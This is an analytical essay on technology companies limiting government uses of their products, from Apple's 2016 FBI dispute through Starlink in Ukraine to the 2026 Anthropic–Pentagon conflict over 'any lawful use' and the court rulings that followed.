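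Apple's *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) explains that the company had already given the FBI the data it held and made engineers available to advise it. But Apple refused to write a version of the phone's operating system that lacked several security features, which would have let the FBI try passcodes by computer until one worked. The government said it would use the software on one phone only. Apple replied that nobody could guarantee this, and that the software could unlock any iPhone in someone's physical possession.

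The search was lawful and a judge had authorised it, but it was much less clear that a judge could make Apple write software. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, a general statute that lets federal courts issue the orders they need to do their work. Congress had passed no law requiring phone makers to defeat their own security. Zillman (2016) reported in Fortune that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, wanted the government to drop its demand and move the debate to Congress.

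On 28 March the Justice Department told the court that the FBI had opened the phone with an outside party's help and no longer needed Apple's. Apple never wrote the software, and no higher court decided whether the order was valid.

Refusing to build something new is generally easier to defend than refusing to supply an existing product. A company told to create something must assign its own staff to the state's project, and the result may endanger people unconnected to the case. Apple's engineers would have had to weaken protections they had built for every customer. But a supplier can exploit this distinction, because it decides how its product works. Apple had deliberately put customers' data beyond its own reach, so almost any help in unlocking a phone would have required new software. A legislature could reasonably respond by regulating phone design, as long as it was willing to defend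 the loss of security for everyone else.

### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017, Google signed a contract with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Thousands of Google employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, and dozens resigned, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018).

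In June 2018 Google announced that it would not seek any more Maven contracts but would not cancel the current one. It wrote that its cloud business "honors its contracts" and would work with the Pentagon to fulfil its obligations, so the military had time to find a replacement. Palantir, a data analytics company, took over the work soon afterwards and was still the main contractor in 2026, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. By then the programme's software had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

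No American law forbade the drone analysis, which the Pentagon had authorised under its general powers. Congress had not limited such uses of AI and was still far from doing so in April 2026, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

Along with its decision on Maven, Google published principles in which it promised not to develop weapons, other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. It said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue. The promise was narrower than it sounded, because Google could have argued that it allowed Maven itself, which the company described as low-resolution object identification meant to save lives.

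Fortune (2025) reported that Google removed the wording on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Google's *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, says that AI has become a general-purpose technology and that companies and democratic governments should work together to support national security. It adds that Google would consider whether a project needed custom development or relied on widely available technology.

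Google's decisions in 2026 followed that line. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. In April it let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. A company that declines to build a weapon but supplies a general model contributes less directly to what the weapon does, but it also knows much less about what it is contributing to. The April deal also went beyond selling an existing product, because Google agreed to adjust the model's safety settings at the government's request.

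Hundreds of employees again signed a protest letter, without success. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that layoffs had weakened the staff's bargaining position, and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. Rivals had also accepted similar terms. Google's 2018 promise, which it could drop without anyone's permission, had lasted less than seven years.

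### Police use of facial recognition

In June 2020, shortly after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, three companies restricted facial recognition within four days. IBM (2020) told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software, though it would keep supporting existing clients, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*. Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, hoping to give Congress time to make rules. Microsoft promised not to sell to American police until there was a national law "grounded in human rights". It had no police customers for the software at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020), so the promise affected only possible future sales.

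Police could lawfully use facial recognition in most of the country, mainly because few legislatures had considered it. San Francisco and several other cities had banned it, as Silicon Republic noted. Amazon and Microsoft tied their limits to a law that Congress was free to write, which came close to what Hussain calls an informal prologue to lawmaking. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said Congress had to act because responsible companies might otherwise leave the market to less scrupulous ones, according to Prothom Alo's *Microsoft won't sell facial recognition tech to police*.

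Smith's worry was justified, as The Independent reported in 2021 that most police departments already bought from lesser-known firms. Because the police could buy elsewhere, the companies could hardly be accused of blocking a public decision, but they also did little for the people whose faces the police were scanning.

Congress passed no such law during the year Amazon had allowed, and in May 2021 Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely. In January 2024 a government inventory revealed that the FBI was using Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis software. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* quotes the company's reply that it had only barred police departments from comparing faces in criminal investigations. Amazon's original announcement had mentioned "police use" without that qualification. Archived copies of its terms of service show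 the narrower wording only from 26 June 2020, more than two weeks after the announcement. The FBI may not have breached even the broader version, since the inventory described searching images for weapons, explosives and nudity and did not mention faces. But police forces and members of the public who relied on the announcement would have misunderstood the rule.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Two days after Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine asked Elon Musk for access to Starlink, the satellite internet service run by his company SpaceX. Musk announced within hours that it was active. Ukrainian troops soon relied on it to talk to their commanders, aim artillery and fly drones.

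Three people told Reuters (2025) that in late September 2022 Musk ordered an engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake. At least a hundred terminals lost service. A Ukrainian military official said that troops failed to surround a Russian position as a result, although Ukraine later recaptured the area. The three people believed that Musk feared a Russian nuclear strike, a fear that some senior American officials shared. Musk had written a few months before the report, "We would never do such a thing," and SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not identify any errors.

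Musk does acknowledge a separate refusal from that period, when he turned down Ukraine's request for Starlink coverage in Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. He says Starlink had never worked there, so he had nothing to switch off.

The two incidents involved the same company and much the same fear, but affected soldiers very differently. Ukraine had never had Starlink service in Crimea, so it had to plan without it. Around Kherson, if Reuters' sources are right, troops had built an operation around Starlink and lost it without warning during the fighting. Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon, where few people could explain what had happened. A supplier that withdraws help mid-operation can leave people worse off than if it had never offered any.

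Ukraine was using Starlink to defend itself against an invasion, which international law permits, and its elected government had authorised the operation. No other company could replace the service, and an analyst told Reuters in 2025 that this was still the case. Starlink then had more than 7,900 satellites in orbit, while its nearest rival had about 650. In Musk's defence, a nuclear war would have harmed many people who had no vote in Ukraine, but the American government was better placed to judge that danger and could have pressed Kyiv to hold back. Musk had been talking to senior officials in Washington for weeks, yet the shutdown surprised American military and diplomatic staff.

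SpaceX's limits have changed since then. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink "for offensive purposes" and had taken steps to prevent it. Later that year the Pentagon agreed to pay for Ukraine's coverage. By August 2026 Ukraine was using Starlink to fly attack drones over Russian-occupied territory, but Musk still barred its use inside Russia, according to the Associated Press's *Zelenskyy gives Ukraine's Order of Freedom award to Musk* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelenskyy wanted him to lift that restriction so that drones could strike deeper, and had asked the United States to help persuade him. Musk considered that a dangerous escalation.

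### Microsoft and the Israeli surveillance unit

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian and two other outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, in a system for monitoring Gaza and the West Bank (Dawn, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review*, 2025). The unit had allegedly stored recordings of civilians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft (2025) replied that its standard terms prohibited such use, and it hired a law firm to investigate.

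On 25 September, Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story and had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. He said Microsoft would continue its cybersecurity work for Israel. He also wrote that "Microsoft is not a government or a country" and that, like any company, it decides what to offer its customers.

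Microsoft could switch the service off, but it did not know what the unit stored there. To protect customers' privacy, its investigators examined only the company's own records, not the unit's files. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get itself. To enforce its terms more strictly, a cloud company would have to look through its customers' data, which most customers and most opponents of surveillance would strongly object to.

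Whether the surveillance was lawful depends on whose law applies. *Anthropic's line in the sand* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, warns that governments can interpret "lawful use" narrowly and in their own favour. The Israeli military ran the programme, and its democratic authority was weakest over the many Palestinians in the West Bank who lived under its control but could not vote for the government that directed it.

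Within days of the first report, the unit seems to have moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to an extract from The Guardian published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. Microsoft acted seven weeks after the story appeared, when the data had probably gone. It has given no sign of restoring the services, but the surveillance may have continued without them.

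Cutting off Unit 8200 is easier to justify than cutting off the troops around Kherson, because Microsoft applied a rule already in its standard terms, investigated before it acted, and withdrew only particular services.

### Dependence and unlimited use

Governments have good reason to worry about relying on one supplier, even when they are doing nothing objectionable. During a quarrel with President Donald Trump in 2025, Musk threatened to decommission the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. He withdrew the threat, but by then NASA's lawyers had examined whether it counted as notice to end the contract. An Italian source told Reuters that Italy needed assurances "that we can't be shut down" before using Starlink for secure communications. In 2026 the Pentagon's Emil Michael complained about having been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor, CSIS reported.

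The companies fear losing any say over a product that keeps changing. Pentobarbital will do in ten years what it does today, whereas an AI service that a ministry buys to summarise documents may later be able to pick out targets. A supplier that agrees to every lawful use agrees to uses nobody has thought of yet, under laws the government will often interpret for itself. Apple worried that if a court could order it to weaken one phone, a court could later order it to build software that turned on customers' microphones. A Google researcher told Nolan that broad military contracts would be hard to tighten once the models became more powerful, and the same concern led Anthropic to refuse to accept "any lawful use" of Claude.

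Suppose the lakeside town rents bait dispensers for its goose cull, and the manufacturer controls them over the internet. The council could have looked elsewhere if the manufacturer had refused at the start. But if the manufacturer switches the dispensers off halfway through the cull, some geese may have eaten just enough to die slowly, and the council has no time to find a replacement. The manufacturer should therefore announce its limits before the town comes to rely on the dispensers, and give notice before changing them. It could fairly switch the dispensers off at once if the council broke the agreed terms by putting them in a playground.

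Advance notice helps a customer only if it has another adequate supplier. When Google decided not to renew its contract, the Pentagon managed tolerably because Palantir was ready to take over. Even with six months' warning from SpaceX in 2022, Ukraine would have had no adequate replacement for Starlink.

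## Anthropic's two contract limits and the Pentagon's demand, 2024 to February 2026

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War began as a negotiation over the terms for a product the department already used and wanted more of. American defence and intelligence agencies had begun using Claude in 2024, mainly through other contractors. Palantir, which had taken over Project Maven from Google, offered Claude on its own platform, and Amazon ran it in a cloud built for classified material.

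In March 2025 the department started using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security work. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes them as better than ordinary Claude at handling classified information and less likely to refuse requests about threats or military operations.

### How the two limits worked

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the limits and lists the facts that neither side disputed. The commercial version of Claude combines safety training, a monitor that can sometimes intervene and a usage policy. Claude Gov's monitor gave prompts a risk score but could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

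The usage policy for the department was also looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei used the term "autonomous weapons" to mean weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. He did not object to the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine or to lawful spying on foreigners.

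The district court found that the two limits were purely contractual, although Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had built them into its models. According to the court, Anthropic could neither enforce the limits technically nor see directly how the department used Claude. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to search millions of Americans' location records, Anthropic would probably have found out only if somebody told it.

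The department did not treat the limits as a security problem at the time. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 its AI office signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received similar agreements with the same ceiling.

### From a new platform to an ultimatum

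Emil Michael took over the department's AI work in August 2025 and read the contracts he had inherited. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that Anthropic's contained "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do", including a ban on using Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes. He set out to renegotiate the terms with every AI supplier.

That autumn the department and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give AI models to the department's three million staff. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two limits. According to Anthropic's complaint, the department then extended its demand to every existing and future use of Claude.

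On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, extended the demand to every contract for AI services. In a memorandum published as *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), he ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to these contracts within 180 days. Defense One (2026) explained that the military's use of AI would then have to meet only the legal standard for any use of force, not a higher standard for machines.

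Amodei and Michael had been negotiating since early December. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) reports that Amodei's illness that month contributed to the delay. On 15 January Amodei sent a detailed defence of the limits. He said they came from knowing how the models behave and were "not second-guessing" the department's military expertise. Michael called the limits "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

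Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. A person told the Associated Press that the tone was cordial. According to the undisputed account of Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the department's partners from working with it. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the government powers over private production for defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

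Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's demand on 26 February. Anthropic said the department's latest draft had made "virtually no progress" on either limit (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic 'cannot in good conscience accede' to Pentagon's demands, CEO says*). Hegseth announced the designation the next day, and it was still in litigation in October (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

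### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave some reasons based on fitness for purpose, claiming that Claude could not do the job safely, and some based on conscience, which would apply even if Claude did the job perfectly.

The argument that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons is a claim about fitness for purpose. Anthropic said that it had neither trained nor tested Claude for this use, and that the model can produce confident but false statements or different answers to the same question. In a CBS News interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Amodei gave the examples of a weapon that shoots a civilian or a soldier on its own side. This argument would no longer hold if the models became reliable enough. Amodei thought the country might eventually need fully autonomous weapons. He had offered to help develop prototypes, but said the department wasn't interested unless it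 could do whatever it wanted from the beginning.

A supplier's doubt that its product is fit for a use usually justifies a warning more easily than a ban. The department and its cloud providers tested each new Claude model before approving it for operations, so they did not have to rely on Anthropic's opinion. Hegseth had written in his memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model does what people intend. A buyer that knows the risks can normally decide to take them. But much of the risk from a faulty weapon falls on civilians who have not agreed to it, which gives its maker a reason to withhold it that is partly one of conscience.

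Amodei also worried about who would control such weapons. Human soldiers use common sense and can refuse an order, but one person or a small group might direct ten million drones. He wanted a public discussion of "who is holding the button and who can say no". More reliable drones would make this problem worse, because they would give the people in charge more power.

Anthropic's main argument on surveillance was that the law was not written for AI. Amodei told CBS that analysing purchased data in bulk "actually isn't illegal" but had never been useful before. This is an argument about democratic authorisation, since legislators can hardly have approved a practice that was not yet feasible. If Amodei is right, Congress should consider the matter, but it doesn't follow that a supplier should set the rule until then. He accepted that leaving a company and the Pentagon to argue this out between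 themselves was "not tenable" in the long term, but he thought Congress moved too slowly to wait for it.

Anthropic also made a fitness claim about surveillance, warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. This can't be the main objection, because accurate surveillance could be worse for the people being watched. The refusal depends more on Amodei's view that mass surveillance of Americans is an abuse of the government's power "even where it's technically legal". This is a claim of conscience, so making Claude more capable would not remove the objection.

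Finally, Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values" and erode the purpose its founders had started it for. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law lets its directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit, though people dispute whether a company can hold values. The limits may also have helped its business. They were popular with its employees and could attract idealistic engineers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026).

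In his January email, Amodei stressed how the models behaved. This was sensible, since a buyer who rejects a supplier's values may still listen to its advice about the product. But the emphasis could make the disagreement look more technical than it was. Better test results might eventually have settled the argument about weapons, but Anthropic would have refused to accept mass surveillance however well the models performed.

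### The department's case

Michael mainly argued that accountable officials should decide how to use what the government buys. In a later interview, transcribed in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026), he recalled telling Anthropic, "You don't tell me where I can fly a plane to." Voters elect the president, the Senate confirms the secretary and Congress controls the budget, but none of them chose Amodei.

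Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. When CBS made the same comparison with Boeing, he replied that generals understand aircraft, whereas AI is new and changes very quickly. This is a fair answer on reliability, since an aircraft maker also tells the air force what its planes cannot safely do. But it is a poor answer on surveillance, because officials don't need to understand how a model works to know that they are building files on citizens.

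Officials' accountability also depends on what voters can find out. Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the military's dealings with AI companies. Still, Congress can demand such records from the Pentagon, and voters have even less say over a private company's policies.

The department's most practical argument was that a supplier's veto is dangerous during operations. Michael said he tested Anthropic's terms with hypothetical attacks. In one, hundreds of drones descend on a base while its troops sleep, and only a laser guided by AI can stop them. He said Anthropic agreed to an exception. In another, hypersonic missiles leave 90 seconds to respond. Michael said Anthropic told him to call whenever he needed an exception. He said 20 people in the room could confirm this.

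Anthropic called this account "patently false". Its spokesman said that every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence (Albergotti, 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*). Michael later wrote in an official memorandum that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role" in operational decisions. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on those decisions beyond the usage policy. In a sworn declaration, Michael explained "approval role" by referring to a meeting on 4 December at which, he said, Anthropic had told him to call in real time for an exception.

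Michael had a good point even if Anthropic's version is correct. Missile defence needed a written exception, and he could not foresee every other case in which a "three-million-person department" might need one. Commanders can at least plan around a fixed limit. Case-by-case exceptions make the supplier's terms more flexible but give it more influence over operations. Anthropic could have avoided this by defining the prohibited uses narrowly in advance, as it says it tried to do.

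CDR Salamander, a retired officer who sides with Michael, compares Anthropic's limits to the conditions that allied governments placed on their troops in Afghanistan. A planner in Kabul might have 2,500 soldiers in a district but be allowed to send only 100 of them into combat. Those conditions could affect a battle without anyone disabling a weapon. Similarly, officers who took a contract seriously might hesitate to use Claude in an emergency, even though Anthropic could not stop them.

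Michael also feared that Anthropic might cut the military off mid-operation, as SpaceX reportedly did to Ukrainian troops around Kherson. American forces had used Claude, through Palantir, in the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Afterwards someone at Anthropic asked Palantir about Claude's role, and a worried Palantir executive told the Pentagon. Michael called this the real "trigger point" of the dispute. Anthropic said it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners, and Amodei assured the department before the deadline that the company did not object to how Claude was used.

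Whatever was said to Palantir, the fear of a sudden shutdown had little technical basis. Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. Claude Gov would have kept running without Anthropic's help, unlike the satellite service in Ukraine, which SpaceX had to keep working. Anthropic could still have declined to supply newer versions. That would have mattered to the department, which wanted the latest models within 30 days of public release, but it would not have stopped an operation already under way.

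Michael's complaint about the 25 pages was probably justified, because a military needs to be able to use a planning tool to plan strikes. But the complaint applied to the old terms, most of which Anthropic had offered to remove by February. Amodei estimated that the remaining limits affected one or two per cent of what the department wanted to do. He said that, as far as Anthropic knew, nobody in the field had ever run into them.

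### Existing law and other suppliers

The department also argued that a company did not need to add its own rules because the department already had to obey the law. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal anyway. Legal limits have advantages over a supplier's. Legislators write them in public, courts interpret them, and they apply to every supplier's product, whereas Anthropic's limits would have applied only to users of Claude.

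The law offered less protection against the two disputed uses. According to Amodei, analysing purchased data was lawful. US policy on autonomous weapons rested largely on the Pentagon's own guidance, which officials can rewrite. In the January memorandum, Hegseth told officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with his strategy. He also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive requirements not set by statute. It is unclear whether the board would ever have waived the rules on autonomous weapons, but rules the department can waive bind it less firmly than an act of Congress.

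Whether a use is lawful also depends on who interprets the law. Toropin and O'Brien note that Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025 without explanation. That month he said he wanted lawyers who gave sound constitutional advice and did not try to be "roadblocks". The dismissals and the remark gave a supplier some reason to want its limits in writing, though they are not evidence that the department planned to break the law.

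Hegseth told Amodei that the department had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. Officials said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work, and that xAI had also accepted it for classified work. Anthropic may have been too cautious if several competent companies saw no problem with the clause, but a company that wants a contract has a reason to keep quiet about its doubts. Fortune (2026) reported that many employees of Google and OpenAI supported Amodei in an open letter.

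The availability of other suppliers also supports Anthropic's case. If the department could easily replace Claude, Anthropic's refusal did not block any public decision. If replacing Claude was difficult, Hegseth was right to worry about a veto but wrong to suggest that he had plenty of choice.

In February 2026 the Pentagon could have replaced Claude, but only slowly. Claude was reportedly the only advanced model in use on the department's classified systems, and Amodei said officers had told him that losing it would set them back six to twelve months or more. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, reported that defence leaders were alarmed to realise how indispensable Anthropic was. Anthropic's offer to keep supplying Claude during a transition would have reduced its leverage over the department, but the offer applied only on Anthropic's own terms.

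### Why the clause mattered if neither side wanted these uses

On the day Amodei refused, Parnell said the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's limits would not have blocked anything the department wanted to do, and it is puzzling that the two sides fought so hard over them.

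Part of the explanation is that the two sides defined the uses differently. Parnell disclaimed illegal surveillance, while Amodei wanted to rule out some legal surveillance as well. Michael told Pirate Wires that domestic surveillance was not the department's business, but he defended the department's use of commercial data to build intelligence profiles. He thought it absurd for an AI company that bought databases and copied much of the internet to object. The department could therefore have sincerely opposed mass surveillance and still wanted to do things that Anthropic's clause might forbid.

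The disclaimer about weapons was also narrower than it sounded. Michael did not deny that the Pentagon wanted autonomous weapons, and gave the example of Golden Dome, a proposed missile shield that would have to identify and destroy warheads from orbit faster than a person could react. By his own account, Anthropic was open to that use. But its offer to make an exception for missile defence relied on separating defensive weapons from offensive ones. Michael rejected that separation, telling Amodei in an email quoted by The Next Web that the military made "no distinction" between them.

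Both sides were also thinking about the future. Parnell could describe what the department wanted in February 2026, but he could not bind its next secretary or predict what an enemy might deploy. Michael wanted to keep options he did not yet need, as military planners usually do, while Anthropic wanted a promise that would outlast the officials who made it. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw AI weapons policy in the Biden administration, told the Washington Post, in the article The Philadelphia Inquirer republished, that the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic to be a reliable supplier and that Anthropic worried about misuse of its technology.

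Suppose the lakeside town's council promises the bait company that it will never put bait near the school but refuses to write that into the contract. The company will wonder why, and the council's honest answer may be that it does not want a bait company deciding what counts as "near". The two could agree about the children's safety and still disagree about who should interpret the rule.

The last drafts suggest that the department and Anthropic had reached this point. The Pentagon told CBS it had accepted the two restrictions in principle. Amodei said one draft appeared to meet Anthropic's terms but included phrases such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate". That wording would have let the department judge its own compliance, leaving Anthropic with little more than Parnell's assurance.

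Even firm wording would have given Anthropic limited protection, because the company could not see how the department used Claude. Enforcement would have depended mainly on the department's own staff. A military lawyer asked to approve a search of purchased data about Americans could have cited the contract to refuse, even if the law allowed the search. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the same lawyer could object only by showing that the search was illegal.

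## How the US government answered and what the courts ruled, February to December 2026

After Amodei refused to accept "all lawful uses" on 26 February 2026, the Department of War could have simply switched to another AI supplier. The government went much further, and within a week it had told every federal agency to stop using Claude, told military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic, and designated the company a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California struck down most of these measures. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, made under a different law, which keeps Claude out of the department's systems.

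### From ending the contract to compelling supply

The mildest response to a supplier's limit is to end the contract, because the buyer doesn't have to prove anything against the supplier. Neither court questioned this option, and Amodei had offered to help the department replace Claude. The first order from Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in March, left the department free to move to other AI suppliers as long as it followed the usual rules.

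A government can also put the terms it wants into every contract, as Hegseth had ordered in January. A company that dislikes a standard clause can decline to bid without being accused of anything. The Supreme Court's decision in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* supports this approach because it lets the government set the terms on which it buys.

The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, had agreed in August 2025 to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. Its March 2026 draft of its own standard contract clause would have given the government the right to use AI systems for any lawful government purpose. The June revision dropped this wording, so the clause no longer guaranteed that the government could use a system in ways the developer's usage policy prohibited.

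A harsher step is to exclude the company from other firms' government work. The government can have a good reason to do this, because a department that cancels its own contract with Anthropic may still receive Claude inside Palantir software. Ordinary procurement rules already partly address this. Officials can bar a contractor after giving it notice and a chance to respond. Other contractors then generally can't give it subcontracts worth more than $45,000, except for off-the-shelf products. The supply chain laws let officials act faster and with fewer safeguards.

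The most severe option is compulsion, which takes away the supplier's freedom to walk away.

### What the Defense Production Act would allow

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. The Act is best known for letting the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, and a company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime. Orders under the Act usually concern how much a company supplies and how soon. In 2020, for example, the government used the Act to get ventilators for Covid-19 patients.

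Hegseth's threat was less typical, because he already had Claude and wanted two contract terms removed. The regulations on priority orders let a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

Anthropic could have argued that the two limits were among its regular terms, since its usage policy for the department had always contained them. It would have had more trouble arguing that the department wanted a different product, because the limits on Claude Gov were only contractual. The government could have replied that a power to compel supply is of little use if a company can defeat it with restrictive terms. Hegseth designated the company a risk instead, so neither court had to decide how far the Act reaches.

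At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth had threatened both to treat Anthropic as essential to national security and to declare it a danger to national security. Lin took this as evidence that the department did not really fear sabotage. The two threats are not quite contradictory, because a buyer that depends heavily on a product has more reason to worry about the supplier's control over it. If the department objected only to the limits, it could solve the problem by having them lifted or by no longer using Claude.

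But the department's written case went further and claimed that Anthropic might secretly tamper with its models. Anyone who believed that would be unlikely to want to force Anthropic to keep training models for the military against its will.

### Two orders on social media and two designations

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump used a Truth Social post to order "EVERY Federal Agency" to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed six months for agencies such as the Department of War to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would bar military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

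Agencies began to comply that day. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Treasury, the housing finance regulator and the nuclear regulator also stopped using Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the defence department, and billions of dollars in total in 2026.

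Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March under two statutes. Congress passed the first in 2010 because it feared foreign attackers could get into military systems through the global trade in information technology. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, uses broader wording.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
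| Conduct covered | Sabotaging a system, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting it | Sabotaging a system, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating it |
| Court that ruled | Federal district court in Northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

The reasons came mainly from a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael had written the day before. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that AI models were "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". He wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and grew further when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

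### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

Lin ruled for Anthropic on all its claims except that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and except for certain claims against agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out the orders.

On its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have taken them anyway. Lin found direct evidence of a retaliatory motive in Hegseth's post, which accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and in Michael's complaints about the press.

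The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without public comment. Lin rejected this partly because Anthropic had kept the two limits for two years while the department praised Claude and gave the company a high security clearance. The record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The government had also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed, so accepting the department's terms would not have removed the supposed danger.

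Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both the criticism and the refusal, so the timing can't show which of them provoked the government. The breadth of the measures is better evidence. A disagreement over military contracts explains why the department would stop buying Claude, but not why the housing finance regulator had to stop too.

The government has more freedom to react to a contractor's speech when it acts as a customer. Lin held that it had gone beyond that role by telling private companies whom they could deal with and making a public example of Anthropic. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not give a yes or no answer when she asked whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

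Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. The company knew that the department disliked its terms, but the government gave it no chance to answer the claim that it was a security risk before acting. A hearing could have corrected Michael's basic mistake of assuming that Anthropic could interfere with models already in use. Lin saw no emergency that justified skipping a hearing, because the department itself decides when to install a new model.

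The statute, Section 3252, concerns an adversary that may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin read it as covering covert attacks. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary because it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". The law also requires the department to explain to Congress which milder measures it considered, and it had not done so. The department's own regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written the assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

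Finally, Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. Michael prepared his memorandum one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the result. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here." The government had also stopped defending Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and conceded that no statute authorised it.

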